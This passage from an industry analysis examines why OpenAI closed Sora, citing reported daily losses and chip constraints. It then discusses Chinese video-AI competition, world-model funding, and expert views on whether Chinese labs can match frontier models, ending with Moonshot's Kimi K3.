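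The best-documented explanation for Sora's closure is financial. *Sora将关停,全球AI视频赛道迎来新阶段*, by Xiao, Li and Ren, draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting and puts Sora's losses at about $1 million a day. They say the product had become a burden on OpenAI as it prepared to go public. The decision was abrupt. In early March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended an Oscars party in Los Angeles, and the company was within weeks of licensing Sora to Hollywood studios.

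Investors have circulated a much higher figure. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026) repeats reports that Sora cost $15 million a day in compute, earned $1.4 million in total from in-app purchases, and used chips that OpenAI needed elsewhere. At $15 million a day, compute would come to about $3.1 billion over the 208 days between the launch of Sora 2 and the closure, against $208 million at the lower rate, and revenue of $1.4 million is too small to explain the difference. OpenAI has confirmed neither number, so the safest conclusion is that Sora cost far more to run than it earned.

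The shortage of chips may have mattered as much as the loss. Chips that OpenAI used to generate videos were unavailable for serving paying ChatGPT users or training its next language model. Kuaishou faced a different choice, because video was already its main business.

The closure also didn't end investment in models of the physical world. World Labs announced $1 billion of new funding in February 2026, and AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, announced just over $1 billion in March. Their investors were betting on systems for robots and designers rather than on an app for making short clips.

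### Catching up in video and catching up in frontier models

Success in video is weak evidence that Chinese companies will also match the most capable general models. Video was an easier target. Movie Gen and Open-Sora 2.0 are small compared with the largest language models, and Sora had publicly shown that diffusion transformers worked at scale, so competitors knew which approach to follow. A lead in video also doesn't last long; fal's founders say the field changes every 30 days.

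Li's panel at AGI-Next discussed whether the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years. Yao Shunyu was optimistic that Chinese teams could catch up quickly once someone else had proved that an approach worked, as they had in electric vehicles. Kling fits that pattern well. But Yao thought leading would require better access to advanced chips, business customers more willing to pay, and more people prepared to bet on entirely new ideas.

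Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was more doubtful. Lin said that Chinese companies used most of their compute to deliver existing products, while OpenAI had plenty left to explore new designs. Bloomberg reported that Lin put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic in that period below 20%. Lin did think scarcity helped in one way, by forcing Chinese teams to make their algorithms and infrastructure more efficient. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all, despite the success of China's open models.

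Chinese developers have made progress since then. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model in the world, meaning the largest that anyone can download and run. Its size shows that a Chinese company could get enough chips to train a very large model under export controls, but not that the model matched the best closed American ones or that Moonshot had compute to spare for the kind of exploration Lin described.
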